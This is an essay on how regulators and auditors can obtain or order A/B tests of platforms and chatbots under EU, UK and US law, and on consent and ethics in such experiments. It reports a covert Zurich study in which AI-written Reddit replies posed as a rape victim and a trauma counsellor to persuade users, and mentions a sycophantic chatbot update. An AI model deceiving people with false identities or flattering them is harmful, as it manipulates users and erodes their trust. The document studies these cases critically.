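AlgorithmWatch wants to know how many people still visit other websites after a search and how many stop at Google's AI summary. While it waited, Agarwal and Sen used their browser extension to answer nearly the same question for desktop users in the United States. Google's data would be far better in some ways because they cover Europe and include phones.

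But traffic figures alone would not show what the summaries caused, because people who get a summary may be asking different questions from people who don't. To isolate the summaries' effect, AlgorithmWatch would need the results of any A/B tests in which Google showed summaries to some users and withheld them from others. Google sent the Commission a risk assessment of AI Overviews before launching them in the EU, according to MLex's *Google’s AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU’s DSA*. If that assessment cites such tests, researchers could use it to work out what to ask for.

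### ChatGPT's designation

AI Overviews fall under the Act because they are part of Google Search. The European Commission designated ChatGPT separately, as a very large online search engine, on 31 August 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties that come with designation. These duties include assessing risks to users' mental well-being. From then on, researchers will also be able to request OpenAI's data under Article 40.

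The label "search engine" fits only part of what ChatGPT does. The Act has no category for large AI services, so the Commission based the label on ChatGPT's ability to search the web. That function has 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. But Vermeulen and Lemoine note that these are only a portion of ChatGPT's European users, and that ordinary conversations don't necessarily involve a search.

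It is not settled whether the Act covers such conversations. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and according to Vermeulen and Lemoine, its decision doesn't appear to separate the service's functions. They compare this with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messages. If the Commission treated ChatGPT the same way, the Act would not cover ordinary chat.

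They also argue that chat could count as a system related to search, and so be included, because the Act requires a company to assess the risks of its service and of "related systems". Even if it doesn't, they argue, researchers can still examine how OpenAI designs and trains its models, because this affects the information people get from a search.

The second argument seems stronger for many A/B tests. Snapchat's messages are separate from its public videos, but ChatGPT chats and searches the web in the same conversation. When OpenAI tests a new default model, the test affects search answers as well as everything else the chatbot writes. A researcher could therefore make a good case for getting the data from the April 2025 test of the sycophantic update, since a model that flatters people may also give them the answers they want about an election or a vaccine. The delegated regulation doesn't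 limit the age of the data, so it shouldn't matter that the test took place before the designation.

The case for access to data is weaker when a test affects only conversation, such as one comparing two voices or a warmer and a cooler tone in personal chats. OpenAI could argue that such a test has nothing to do with search. Researchers would use these tests to study loneliness and emotional dependence, which Fang and colleagues measured. This kind of influence is the most particular to chatbots, but the right to data about it may be the least certain unless the Commission or a court adopts the broader reading.

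OpenAI's EU subsidiary is in Ireland, so Coimisiún na Meán will decide on these requests too. It would have until about the end of April 2027 to respond to an application made in the first days of that January. Companion apps such as Replika will remain outside Article 40 unless they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU and the Commission finds that they, too, count as online platforms or search engines.

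## What regulators and auditors can demand

A researcher who wants private data under the Digital Services Act has to persuade a national coordinator to request it. Regulators can demand the data themselves, and the largest services must cooperate with an auditor every year. Depending on the law, a regulator or auditor may be able to see the results of past tests or have the company explain its testing, run a new test, or change the service for some users.

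A regulator can order an A/B test only if it has the power to change the service, which some other tests don't require. Suppose a regulator is worried about the warmer chatbot in the invented test. It could order the company to put 1,000 fixed questions to both versions and count the flattering answers. This would measure how the chatbot behaves but not how it influences people, because no users take part. To measure influence, the company has to give the two versions to different people and find out what happens to them, which changes the service those people receive.

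This table lists each provision beside the strongest demand that its wording clearly supports:

| Demand | Provisions |
|---|---|
| See the results of past tests | Digital Services Act, Articles 34, 40(1) and 67; Minnesota's law on social media |
| Have testing explained | Digital Services Act, Articles 40(3), 69 and 72; Digital Markets Act, Article 21; US Federal Trade Commission orders |
| Have a test performed | Digital Services Act, Article 37; UK Online Safety Act, section 100 |
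| Have the service changed for some users | UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, section 69 |

### Test results and explanations in the EU

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (text published by the Council of the EU) requires the largest services to assess their systemic risks every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to the European Commission or a Digital Services Coordinator on request. If a company cites an A/B test in its assessment, a regulator can ask for the documents on that test. But the article doesn't prescribe a method, so a company can assess the risk to teenagers' well-being without running an experiment.

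Article 40(1) gives the Commission and the coordinator in the company's home country access to any data they need to monitor compliance, not only the data the company chose to cite. Under Article 67, the Commission can also demand information by formal decision, including from the company's auditors. It can fine the company up to 1% of its annual turnover for a misleading answer. These powers should be enough to obtain a test's individual records as well as its averages.

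Researchers have to guess which tests exist, but Article 40(3) obliges companies to explain the "testing of their algorithmic systems" when the Commission or the coordinator asks. A regulator could reasonably ask which experiments a company ran on its feed last year and which outcomes it measured. The text in Prighter covers search engines as well as platforms, so it will apply to ChatGPT too.

The Commission can inspect a company's premises under Article 69, examine its records, question staff and demand explanations of algorithms. Article 72, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, lets it order access to databases and appoint independent experts to help. An academic could therefore reanalyse a company's tests for the Commission without becoming a vetted researcher. The Commission can also order a company to retain documents, which would preserve the records of old tests.

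The Digital Markets Act, a separate EU law on competition, gives the Commission similar powers over the companies it covers. Article 21 lets the Commission require access to their data, algorithms and "information about testing", according to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 20 - 43)*.

The public may learn little from the data regulators obtain under Article 40(1), because regulators may use it only to check compliance and must take account of trade secrets. Vetted researchers, by contrast, must promise to publish.

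### Whether the Commission can order an experiment

None of these articles mentions changing the service to study its effects. Article 35 comes closest, because it requires companies to reduce the risks they find and lists "testing and adapting their algorithmic systems" among the possible measures. But the listed measures are optional, and a company can argue that rewriting its terms of service or adding parental controls is enough.

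Under Article 36, when there is a serious threat to public security or public health, the Commission can require a company to assess whether its service contributes to the threat, take measures against it and report the measures' "quantitative impact". A randomised experiment would be the best way to measure that impact. However, the company chooses the measures, and the Commission can require them for only three months at first.

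Article 72 has the broadest wording. It lets the Commission take "the necessary actions" to monitor compliance. The Commission's lawyers could argue that an experiment is necessary if nobody has tested a risky feature. But the orders the article names concern data, algorithms and documents that already exist. An experiment would change the service for its users, and a court would probably expect the law to mention such a large intrusion.

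The Commission would have more leverage once it had opened a case. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that a company can avoid a fine by offering commitments, which the Commission then makes binding. If the Commission suspected that an endless feed was keeping teenagers awake, the platform could commit to testing a feed with a stopping point and reporting the effect on sleep. The Commission could reject an offer it considered too weak. The test would still be closer to a commissioned test than an ordered one, because the company has to propose it. But a possible fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover gives the company a strong reason to make a good offer.

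### What an auditor can test

The annual audit is a better legal basis for a new test. The European Commission's rules for these audits, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), define a test as "measurements, experiments or other checks" that an auditor uses to assess compliance. Auditors must perform tests when they have reasonable doubts about compliance or consider tests necessary. The company must provide staff, resources and access to its testing environments, and may not influence the auditor's choice of methods. An introductory recital also mentions tests in "production systems", meaning the live service.

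An auditor could use this wording to argue for an A/B test. Suppose Instagram's optional setting for hiding likes is one of its safeguards for teenagers. The Act requires safeguards to be effective, and whether this one is effective is a causal question. The auditor may use experiments and test the live service, and Meta must provide the necessary resources. The auditor could therefore ask Meta to switch the setting on for a random half of new teenage accounts and survey both groups.

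The final step is the weak point, because the regulation doesn't explicitly require a company to change its product for users at an auditor's request. Its examples of tests in production systems are data scraping (collecting what the service displays) and adversarial testing (trying to make it fail). An auditor can do both without altering anyone else's experience. The definition also limits tests to assessing compliance, but this is a smaller obstacle because the Act's duties cover a wide range of risks.

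When auditors assess safeguards, the regulation requires them to compare how the company addressed the risks before and after it introduced the measures. This is weaker evidence than an experiment. If a platform introduces a bedtime reminder in June and teenagers are sleeping better in July, the cause may be the reminder or the start of the school holidays. An experiment could separate the two, because a randomly chosen control group would have the same holidays. The regulation sets only a minimum, so auditors can also propose an experiment.

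Auditors also have commercial reasons not to insist on an experiment. The company selects and pays them, and although the Act forbids fees that depend on the result, an audit firm that hopes to be hired again next year has little to gain from demanding an expensive experiment. The firm could instead recommend one in a report that is not fully positive. The company would then have a month to say how it will respond, and could decline if it gave reasons.

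### What published audits contain

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* compares how auditors checked the recommender systems of Facebook, YouTube, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok and X in the first round of audits. None of the methods it describes involved assigning users at random.

YouTube's auditor came closest to running an experiment. It changed the available settings and inspected the recommendations before and after. The institute considers this the most robust approach of the six. The auditors of Pinterest and Snapchat read code and documentation, while Facebook's auditor reviewed documents and a sample change to a recommender system. X's auditor reduced its planned testing because the experts it needed were unavailable.

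These methods were reasonable for some of the questions. The rules in this comparison require platforms to explain their recommender systems and let users choose a feed that isn't based on profiling. An auditor can test that option by selecting it and checking whether the feed changes, but this measures only what users are shown. The audits of companies' risk assessments and safeguards should address whether the alternative feed makes people calmer or better informed.

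*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes new risks, policies and counts of labelled videos in its passages on child safety and generative AI, but no randomised experiments. The risk reports are long, so some may cite a test that these passages leave out. One of the new risks, which Google added, is that users would develop unhealthy relationships with chatbots. An influence audit could measure how much a particular design contributes to this risk, which Google can't do by listing it.

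An experiment might add evidence to a dispute between Pornhub and its auditor, FTI Consulting. Pornhub refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe alternatives. FTI rejected the argument and found the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub's claim is causal, and a company could test it by introducing the checks for some randomly chosen adults first. It would quickly learn how many left. To find out where they went, it would have to ask them or track them with their permission, because its own logs end when they leave the site.

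### Britain's two testing powers

British law refers to tests more directly. Section 100 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* allows Ofcom, the communications regulator, to make an online service "obtain or generate information". It also lets Ofcom watch remotely while the service performs a test. According to Ofcom's guidance, the section doesn't explicitly grant the power to order a test, but the provision on remote viewing implies it. Another part of the Act explicitly lets Ofcom require a test during an inspection if it gives at least seven days' notice.

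Ofcom's guidance mostly describes tests that don't involve users. For example, Ofcom might supply a set of illegal images and ask a platform to show how many its software detects. Ofcom expects to use a separate test environment where one is available and to test on the live service only in exceptional cases. The company's employees would run the test while Ofcom's staff watched, probably by screen sharing, and the company would usually hand over only totals and averages.

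Ofcom could argue that the same power covers an A/B test. "Generate information" is a broad phrase, and the Act lists research on online safety among the purposes for which Ofcom may demand information. The main obstacle is that every demand must be proportionate. Ofcom's example of how a live test might affect users is a slower service, which is much less serious than a change in someone's mood or beliefs. Ofcom also doesn't expect to require open-ended or continuous tests. A six-week trial would have a fixed end, but Ofcom would have to justify its length.

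The subject matter is another limit, because the Act's duties on algorithms mainly concern illegal content and content harmful to children. Ofcom would find an experiment on adults' political opinions harder to justify than one on whether a new ranking shows teenagers less material about self-harm.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has a power much better suited to A/B testing. Section 69 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act lets the CMA require a firm to "vary their usual conduct" for some or all of its users in order to generate information. The CMA can also require the firm to perform a specified test. A firm that varies its conduct for a randomly chosen group of users and records the results is in effect running an A/B test.

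This part of the Act came into force on 1 January 2025 and mainly concerns firms with "strategic market status". *A New Legal Dawn for Big Tech in the UK* (Green, White and colleagues, 2025) explains this status as substantial, entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. Google was given this status in general search by the CMA in October 2025, so the CMA could now order it to withhold AI Overviews from a random 1% of British users for a month and report how often each group visited other websites. This would repeat Agarwal and Sen's experiment without volunteers or a browser extension, and it would include phones.

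The CMA could use the power to study only some kinds of influence. Its task under this part of the Act is to deal with market power, so it can easily justify measuring where people click or which service they choose, but it would struggle to justify measuring whether a feed made them lonely. Outside researchers can't use the power themselves, although they could suggest a test or help the CMA design one.

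Neither regulator appears to have ordered a randomised experiment on users. In a more typical use of its powers, Ofcom demanded information from the message board 4chan in June 2025 for an investigation into whether the site was complying with the Online Safety Act (*Final legal notice requiring the provision of specified information*, 2025).

### Experiments as evidence in competition cases

Competition authorities have relied on experimental evidence before. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. Google showed its service at the top of the page, while its algorithms pushed rival services down. To prove that this mattered, the Commission had to show that position itself influences what people click, because the highest results could get the most clicks by being the most relevant.

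The Commission answered this objection with evidence that when the first result dropped to third place, its clicks fell by about half. Since the result itself was the same, its relevance couldn't explain the fall. The Commission was applying the reasoning behind an A/B test to a ranking algorithm's influence on behaviour.

The choice of comparison also mattered in the appeal. Google submitted its own analyses of how much traffic its rivals would have received without the prominent display of its service. In 2021 the EU's General Court found these unconvincing, partly because they ignored the demotion of rivals that went with the display. The Court of Justice upheld the fine in 2024. An auditor who tests only one part of a design can similarly underestimate the effect of the whole design.

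The case is a precedent for using experimental evidence, but not for ordering a company to produce it. It also concerned clicks, which companies already record, unlike teenagers' well-being.

### What US regulators can obtain

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to answer detailed questions even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies that offer chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI. It asked how they measure, test and monitor the harm that chatbots acting as companions may do to children and teenagers. A full answer would have to cover any relevant A/B tests.

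These orders don't require new experiments. The FTC also tends to publish what it learns slowly and in aggregate. It began a similar study of social media and video streaming companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. By the time such a report appears, a company may have replaced the product it tested several times.

The FTC can also demand evidence when it investigates a possible offence. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. These could include the tests behind a decision to release a model, although the documents may never become public.

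Two other measures would give outsiders more access, but neither provides for new experiments. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would make platforms cooperate with research projects approved by the National Science Foundation, but its draft text doesn't mention experiments. The bill had stalled in the Senate when Thorburn and colleagues wrote about it in 2024. Minnesota's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act requires platforms to release the results of their experiments. It was due to take effect on 1 July 2025, but Thorburn and colleagues were unsure whether it would survive a legal challenge.

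Under Minnesota's approach, companies have to disclose test results without waiting for a request, so regulators and auditors don't need to know which tests to ask for. But Thorburn and colleagues warn that this may discourage companies from measuring harm.

### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment's protection of free speech may prevent American regulators from requiring tests at all. Thorburn and colleagues explain that a platform may be expressing a judgement when it decides which posts to show first, much as a newspaper does when it chooses its front page. If the government makes the platform change that order, this may be compelled speech. The same problem could arise even if the change were temporary and academics had designed it without government influence.

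The Supreme Court strengthened this argument a month after it was published. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the majority said that a platform engages in expression when it applies its own content standards to compile a feed. But the court expressly left open whether the same is true of an algorithm that responds only to users' behaviour and gives them whatever they seem to want. A regulator could argue that a test of ranking by predicted clicks falls under this open question. Large platforms usually combine such predictions with rules about content, however, so they could reply that their feeds do express a judgement.

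Another reply is that an experiment doesn't favour any message. A regulator could order a platform to compare its usual feed with a chronological one for a few weeks, without trying to raise or lower particular posts. This would intrude much less than a permanent rule about what to show. But a court might ask whether the government could learn the same thing without compelling anyone, and the platform would point to studies such as the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which used browser extensions. The regulator would then have to show that these studies can't answer its question, for example because they leave out phone use or teenagers.

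The objection is weaker against a law that requires only disclosure, because the company doesn't have to change its feed. But in September 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that a California law probably violated the First Amendment by making platforms report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A requirement to disclose test results is easier to defend because the results describe what happened to users, whereas defining hate speech requires the company to take a position on a controversial subject.

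Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's answers count as anyone's speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech. If other courts agree, regulators may be freer to order tests of chatbots than of feeds. But a company could argue that because it chooses how its model should behave, an order to make the model warmer or cooler toward users interferes with the company's own expression.

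Companies can avoid these constitutional questions by agreeing to a test. Thorburn and colleagues suggest that direct legal mandates may be possible only outside the United States. An American regulator that wants a new experiment may therefore do best to negotiate a settlement in which the company accepts the change to its service in return for ending the case.

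## Consent and research ethics

A settlement that lets independent auditors use a company's A/B testing system needs the company's agreement, but not that of the users whose feed or chatbot would change. Two earlier experiments, one on Facebook and one on Reddit, influenced people without asking them first, and both caused a scandal when they became known.

### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

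For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some of the emotional posts in people's News Feeds to find out whether moods spread between friends online. The experiment included 689,003 people who used the site in English. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). Kramer worked at Facebook, and the other two were at Cornell University when the experiment took place.

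Facebook withheld some positive posts from the feeds of one group of users and some negative posts from the feeds of another. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. Each time someone loaded their feed, the system left out each post of the relevant kind with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the person's user ID. The withheld posts stayed visible on friends' own pages. Each group had its own control group, for which Facebook left out a similar share of posts at random.

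The outcome was how often people used positive and negative words in their own posts that week. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand and 0.4 more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.7 fewer negative words per thousand and 0.6 more positive ones. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations.

Kramer and colleagues concluded from an experiment on Facebook that friends' emotions influence our own. But Facebook didn't ask anyone how they felt, and people who see gloomy posts may write less cheerfully out of tact. The effects were so small that the experiment probably made little difference to most people's week, although we can't tell from an average how it affected someone who was already depressed.

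"Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks" argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened an account. Cornell's institutional review board, the committee that reviews research on people, decided that the project fell outside the university's human research protection programme because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes.

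After the criticism, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the journal follows the Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with human subjects, but that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to. Verma defended the decision to publish but was concerned that Facebook's methods might not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. Facebook later admitted that it had gone about the study the wrong way, according to Swissinfo.

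Cornell's reasoning looks weak because the paper credits all three authors with designing the research. Only Kramer ran the experiment and analysed the data, but the other two, both academics, helped decide what would happen to users, and their university's board did not review whether it was acceptable. An influence audit could hardly avoid review on the same grounds, since outsiders would design it and its purpose would not be internal to the company.

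### Covert AI persuasion on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written arguments in these discussions without telling the users or the forum's moderators.

Their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes a system that randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. For a generic reply, the language models were given only the post. For a personalised one, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third kind came from a model trained on past comments that had earned deltas. The system drafted 16 replies to each post, and a model picked the best in a knockout tournament.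 The researchers say they checked every comment for harmful content.

Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and the third kind 9%. Human comments earned one about 3% of the time. Because the researchers randomly assigned posts to the three kinds of AI reply, the experiment is reasonable evidence that personalisation made little difference. It is weaker evidence that AI persuades better than people, since they did not randomly assign posts to human or AI replies. They also discarded every post that later disappeared, which left 478 of 1,061 posts.

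Many of the replies were persuasive partly because they made false claims about the writer's identity or experience. *META*, by the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 42.9% claimed some identity or personal experience. The users had not given informed consent, but the model that profiled them was instructed not to worry about ethics or privacy because they had "provided informed consent", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

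A university ethics committee had reviewed the project in April 2024. At the time, the project was one of four studies on whether AI could reduce polarisation, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. According to the moderators, the researchers later replaced the planned arguments about values with personalised ones, without consulting the committee again.

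The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and informed the forum on 26 April. They wanted an apology, a commitment not to publish the results, and a rule that researchers must get moderators' permission before experimenting on a community. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, but it called the risks minimal and said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Reddit banned the accounts used in the experiment and announced legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish.

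The researchers defended the secrecy by saying that the subject was important and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. The moderators replied that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone. This is only a partial answer, because tests on a copy can't show whether a live reader changes their mind. But researchers can also study live readers with their consent. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people agreed to conversations without learning whether their partner was a human or an AI.

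Individual consent would not have addressed all of the harm from the Reddit experiment. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert of Cornell, who asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. That loss of trust affects even members who never encountered one of the experiment's AI accounts.

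### Informed consent and its exceptions

Informed consent means that people agree to take part in research after learning its purpose, what will happen to them, the risks, and their right to leave at any time. Under a waiver of consent, an ethics board lets researchers proceed without it. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, list four conditions for a waiver in the United States:

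- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- The waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare.
- The researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver.
- Where appropriate, participants receive more information afterwards.

The current Common Rule adds that researchers may use identifiable data under a waiver of consent only if the study would be impracticable without them.

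Minimal risk means, roughly, no more risk than people face in everyday life. Debriefing means telling participants afterwards what happened and why. In an interview for the Horizons article *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst adds that a study without consent must be expected to produce enough knowledge to justify it, and that the debriefing must let people withdraw their data.

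Facebook's experiment might have met the first three US conditions. Facebook already hid many posts from users' feeds every day, and asking users whether they wanted to see fewer happy posts would have changed how they reacted. But Facebook did not debrief the users, who learned of the experiment from the news, if at all.

The Zurich study fails the first condition. Hurst thinks the invented trauma therapist would probably have disqualified it as low-risk research, though she admits a committee might not have foreseen this persona. She would also have required the moderators' permission, just as researchers need a school's permission to work with its pupils. The moderators say they would have refused. Their refusal would not have justified waiving consent as impracticable, because researchers who expect people to refuse should respect their wishes rather than avoid asking.

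### Which rules bind companies, universities and regulators

The Common Rule applies to research that US federal agencies conduct or fund, and many universities also apply it to their other research. A company testing its own product with its own money normally doesn't have to follow it, although Maryland law extends it to all research on people. According to *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024), the DETOUR Act, proposed in Congress, would have required online services to notify users and obtain their consent for any behavioural or psychological experiment, including A/B tests.

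European law requires ethics review of clinical trials, but review of social research depends largely on the country, the university and the funder. The European Commission's rules on data access under the Digital Services Act don't require researchers to show approval from an ethics committee. Knott and colleagues had asked for a rigorous ethics review of new experiments, since companies' own procedures often don't include one. The omission is less serious because the final rules cover only existing data.

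A regulator that orders a test is normally using a legal power, not conducting research as these rules define it. It must still act proportionately and respect fundamental rights, but no ethics committee has to approve the plan. The company would be obeying the law. An ordered test could therefore reach millions of people without anyone being specifically responsible for protecting them.

A regulator could voluntarily seek ethics review for the tests it orders. The research assurance board of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, approved the persuasion experiments with human and AI partners, as did an Oxford University ethics committee. A law that lets regulators order tests should require such a review.

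### Data protection is a separate question

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone who processes personal data needs a legal ground. Consent is one ground, but there are others, and the data-access rules rely on those:

| Who processes the data | Ordinary personal data | Sensitive data, such as health or political opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | A task in the public interest, or legitimate interests | Substantial public interest, or scientific research |
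| Company | A legal obligation | Substantial public interest |

A public university would usually rely on public interest as its legal basis for using the data, and a private institute on legitimate interests. Neither needs consent from every user whose records appear in an old A/B test, which would often be impossible to get. But the researchers must show that they have assessed the risks to those users' privacy.

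These grounds make it lawful to handle the records, but they don't make it acceptable to change what someone sees, which carries different risks. The company's legal obligation also covers only the processing needed to provide the data in a reasoned request, so it would be hard to extend that obligation to a new experiment that creates data about people's moods.

Articles 60 and 61 of the EU's AI Act require companies that test certain AI systems in real-world conditions to obtain freely given informed consent, as Stravato Emes notes. The consent rule has a narrow exception for law enforcement. Companies must tell participants the purpose and duration of the test, and participants can leave at any time and have their data deleted. A test can last up to six months, with one possible extension of the same length.

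But these articles concern high-risk systems that are not yet on the market, such as software for marking exams or screening job applicants. The list of high-risk uses includes AI intended to influence how people vote, but not ordinary feeds or general-purpose chatbots. Most influence audits would also test products that people already use. So a company needs consent to try out exam-marking software on students, but these articles don't require consent to give the same students a more flattering chatbot.

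### Whether terms of service are enough

Companies already run thousands of tests on users who have agreed only to the terms of service. If that is acceptable for profit, it may seem strange to require fuller consent for an audit meant to protect those users, since a given version of a feed affects them in the same way whoever chose it.

Knott and colleagues point out that Twitter's terms allowed experiments for the business purpose of improving its algorithm. This covered the chronological holdout and its later reanalysis. A test that outsiders design to look for harm has a different purpose from the one users agreed to, so they consider explicit consent vital.

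Mentioning audits in a company's terms would not solve the ethical problem, because few people read the terms and users can't refuse one clause and keep the service. Sen and colleagues report that legal scholars and review boards don't regard using a platform as meaningful agreement to take part in research. If this view is right, companies' own tests also lack informed consent, so those tests don't justify looser rules for auditors, and companies may need stricter ones.

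The argument for A/B testing is more convincing without any appeal to consent. Many A/B tests are acceptable because they compare two versions that the company could reasonably have given to everyone. Public attitudes to such tests are not very consistent. Meyer and colleagues asked 5,873 people in 16 studies about subjects ranging from health care to the design of self-driving cars (*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, 2019). People often thought it appropriate to give everyone option A, or everyone option B, without testing either, but inappropriate to assign the two at random to find out which was better.

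This suggests that public discomfort alone is a poor reason to forbid an audit. If a company may give all its users a warmer chatbot, it is hard to see why giving it to half of them and measuring the result would wrong them more. However, people may not always dislike an experiment more than the versions it compares. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn found in *Critical Condition* that people disliked a corporate experiment no more than they disliked the worse of its two versions.

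Either finding supports audits only when both versions being tested are acceptable. Meyer and colleagues' work therefore doesn't justify the Zurich study, because nobody could have defended a policy of having fake rape survivors argue with every member of r/ChangeMyView. An influence audit could have the same problem, because auditors will be most interested in the versions they suspect of causing harm.

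### Users who need more protection

Auditors also have reasons to study people whom ordinary research might leave out, such as teenagers. US rules generally require a parent's permission and the child's own agreement before a child takes part in research, although a review board can sometimes waive these requirements. Parents who give permission may supervise their children more closely than other parents do, so a study that requires permission could miss the teenagers at greatest risk. Excluding all minors would be worse, because regulators would then have no experimental evidence about the group they most want to protect. A reasonable compromise is to test only protective changes on minors, such as a feed with a stopping point, and compare them with the product minors already use.

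People in distress are harder to accommodate. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If so, a test with 100,000 users would include about 70 of them. Sen and colleagues recommend screening out people who are especially susceptible. A company could do this by scanning conversations, but that would be intrusive, and excluding these people would prevent auditors from detecting harm to those most likely to suffer it. Auditors may have to study this group through past tests instead.

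People can decline to answer questions about their mood or politics, so the sensitivity of these outcomes is less of an obstacle than it may appear. But the questions can also affect the people who answer them. Sen and colleagues describe a study by Clifford and Sullivan in which a survey with 18 questions about conspiracy theories increased belief in them by 3%. The effect mostly disappeared when the questions offered an alternative explanation alongside the conspiracy.

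### Consent and stopping rules for three kinds of test

The protection users need depends on whether the audit analyses a completed test, gives them a version that is probably less harmful than the current one, or gives them one that may be more harmful.

| Kind of audit | Consent | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis of a finished test | Usually unnecessary for existing records; necessary for new survey answers | No exposure to stop; warn the regulator if a harmful version is still in use |
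| Test of a less harmful version | Explicit consent, or a waiver with public notice, an opt-out and a debriefing | If the new version does harm, or clearly works so well that everyone should have it |
| Assignment to a suspected harm | Explicit informed consent from adults, without exception | At the first credible sign of serious harm, and at once for any participant who wants to leave |

Reanalysing existing data doesn't change anyone's experience, so its main risk is to privacy, but it can still upset people. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes how researchers retracted a paper based on Reddit posts after complaints, and apologised for the distress it had caused the community.

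Auditors must also decide whether to use data from an unethical test. The r/ChangeMyView moderators opposed publication of the experiment on their forum because publishing it would reward the researchers and encourage others. With a company's own test, the incentives are reversed. If OpenAI's test of its sycophantic model harmed users, refusing to analyse the data would spare the company embarrassment without helping those users.

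Testing a less harmful version is the easiest kind of new experiment to justify, because the control group keeps what it already has and the other group should be better off. This is why Nyhan and colleagues gave people less like-minded content but not more. But auditors can be wrong about which version is less harmful. Before Facebook's experiment, some researchers thought that friends' happy posts made people feel worse by comparison, which implied that hiding those posts would be less harmful than showing them.

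The test therefore needs a stopping rule even if everyone expects it to help. The auditors should write the rule in advance, because checking the results repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. If there is no real effect, someone who checks five times during a test and stops whenever a result passes the usual 5% threshold has about a 14% chance of stopping early or finding a false effect at the last check. Using a stricter threshold for each check solves this. It makes sense to require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, because losing a result to a false alarm is better than continuing to harm participants.

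Deliberately exposing people to a suspected harm is closest to what Sen and colleagues call a social challenge study. The name comes from medical challenge trials, in which healthy volunteers agree to let doctors infect them. The doctors use the smallest dose that will answer the research question, monitor the volunteers and have treatment ready. Sen and colleagues want similar limits on how often, how intensely and for how long people encounter harmful content online. They also want researchers to first show that simulations or existing data can't answer the question.

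Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a very flattering chatbot makes adults neglect their friends. Volunteers could use it for four weeks and answer a short survey each week. An independent board would see the results by group and end the test if satisfaction with friendships fell by more than an agreed amount. Software would also monitor individual conversations for signs of crisis. Anyone who showed such signs would immediately return to the ordinary chatbot and be offered help, regardless of the group averages.

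Consent doesn't make every test of AI's influence on users lawful. Jaidka and Ahmed note that the AI Act bans systems that use purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour, so a company might have to show that its test version falls outside the ban.

### How much to tell participants

The Zurich researchers avoided paid volunteers partly because people may behave differently when they know they are being observed. Companies give the same reason. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025), which tested a social network's defences against abusive accounts, argues that a consent form would have changed users' behaviour and attracted an unrepresentative group. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) reports an experiment that inflated the download counts of software packages without telling the people who saw them. It argues that the risk was low and that full consent would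 have made the setting unrealistic.

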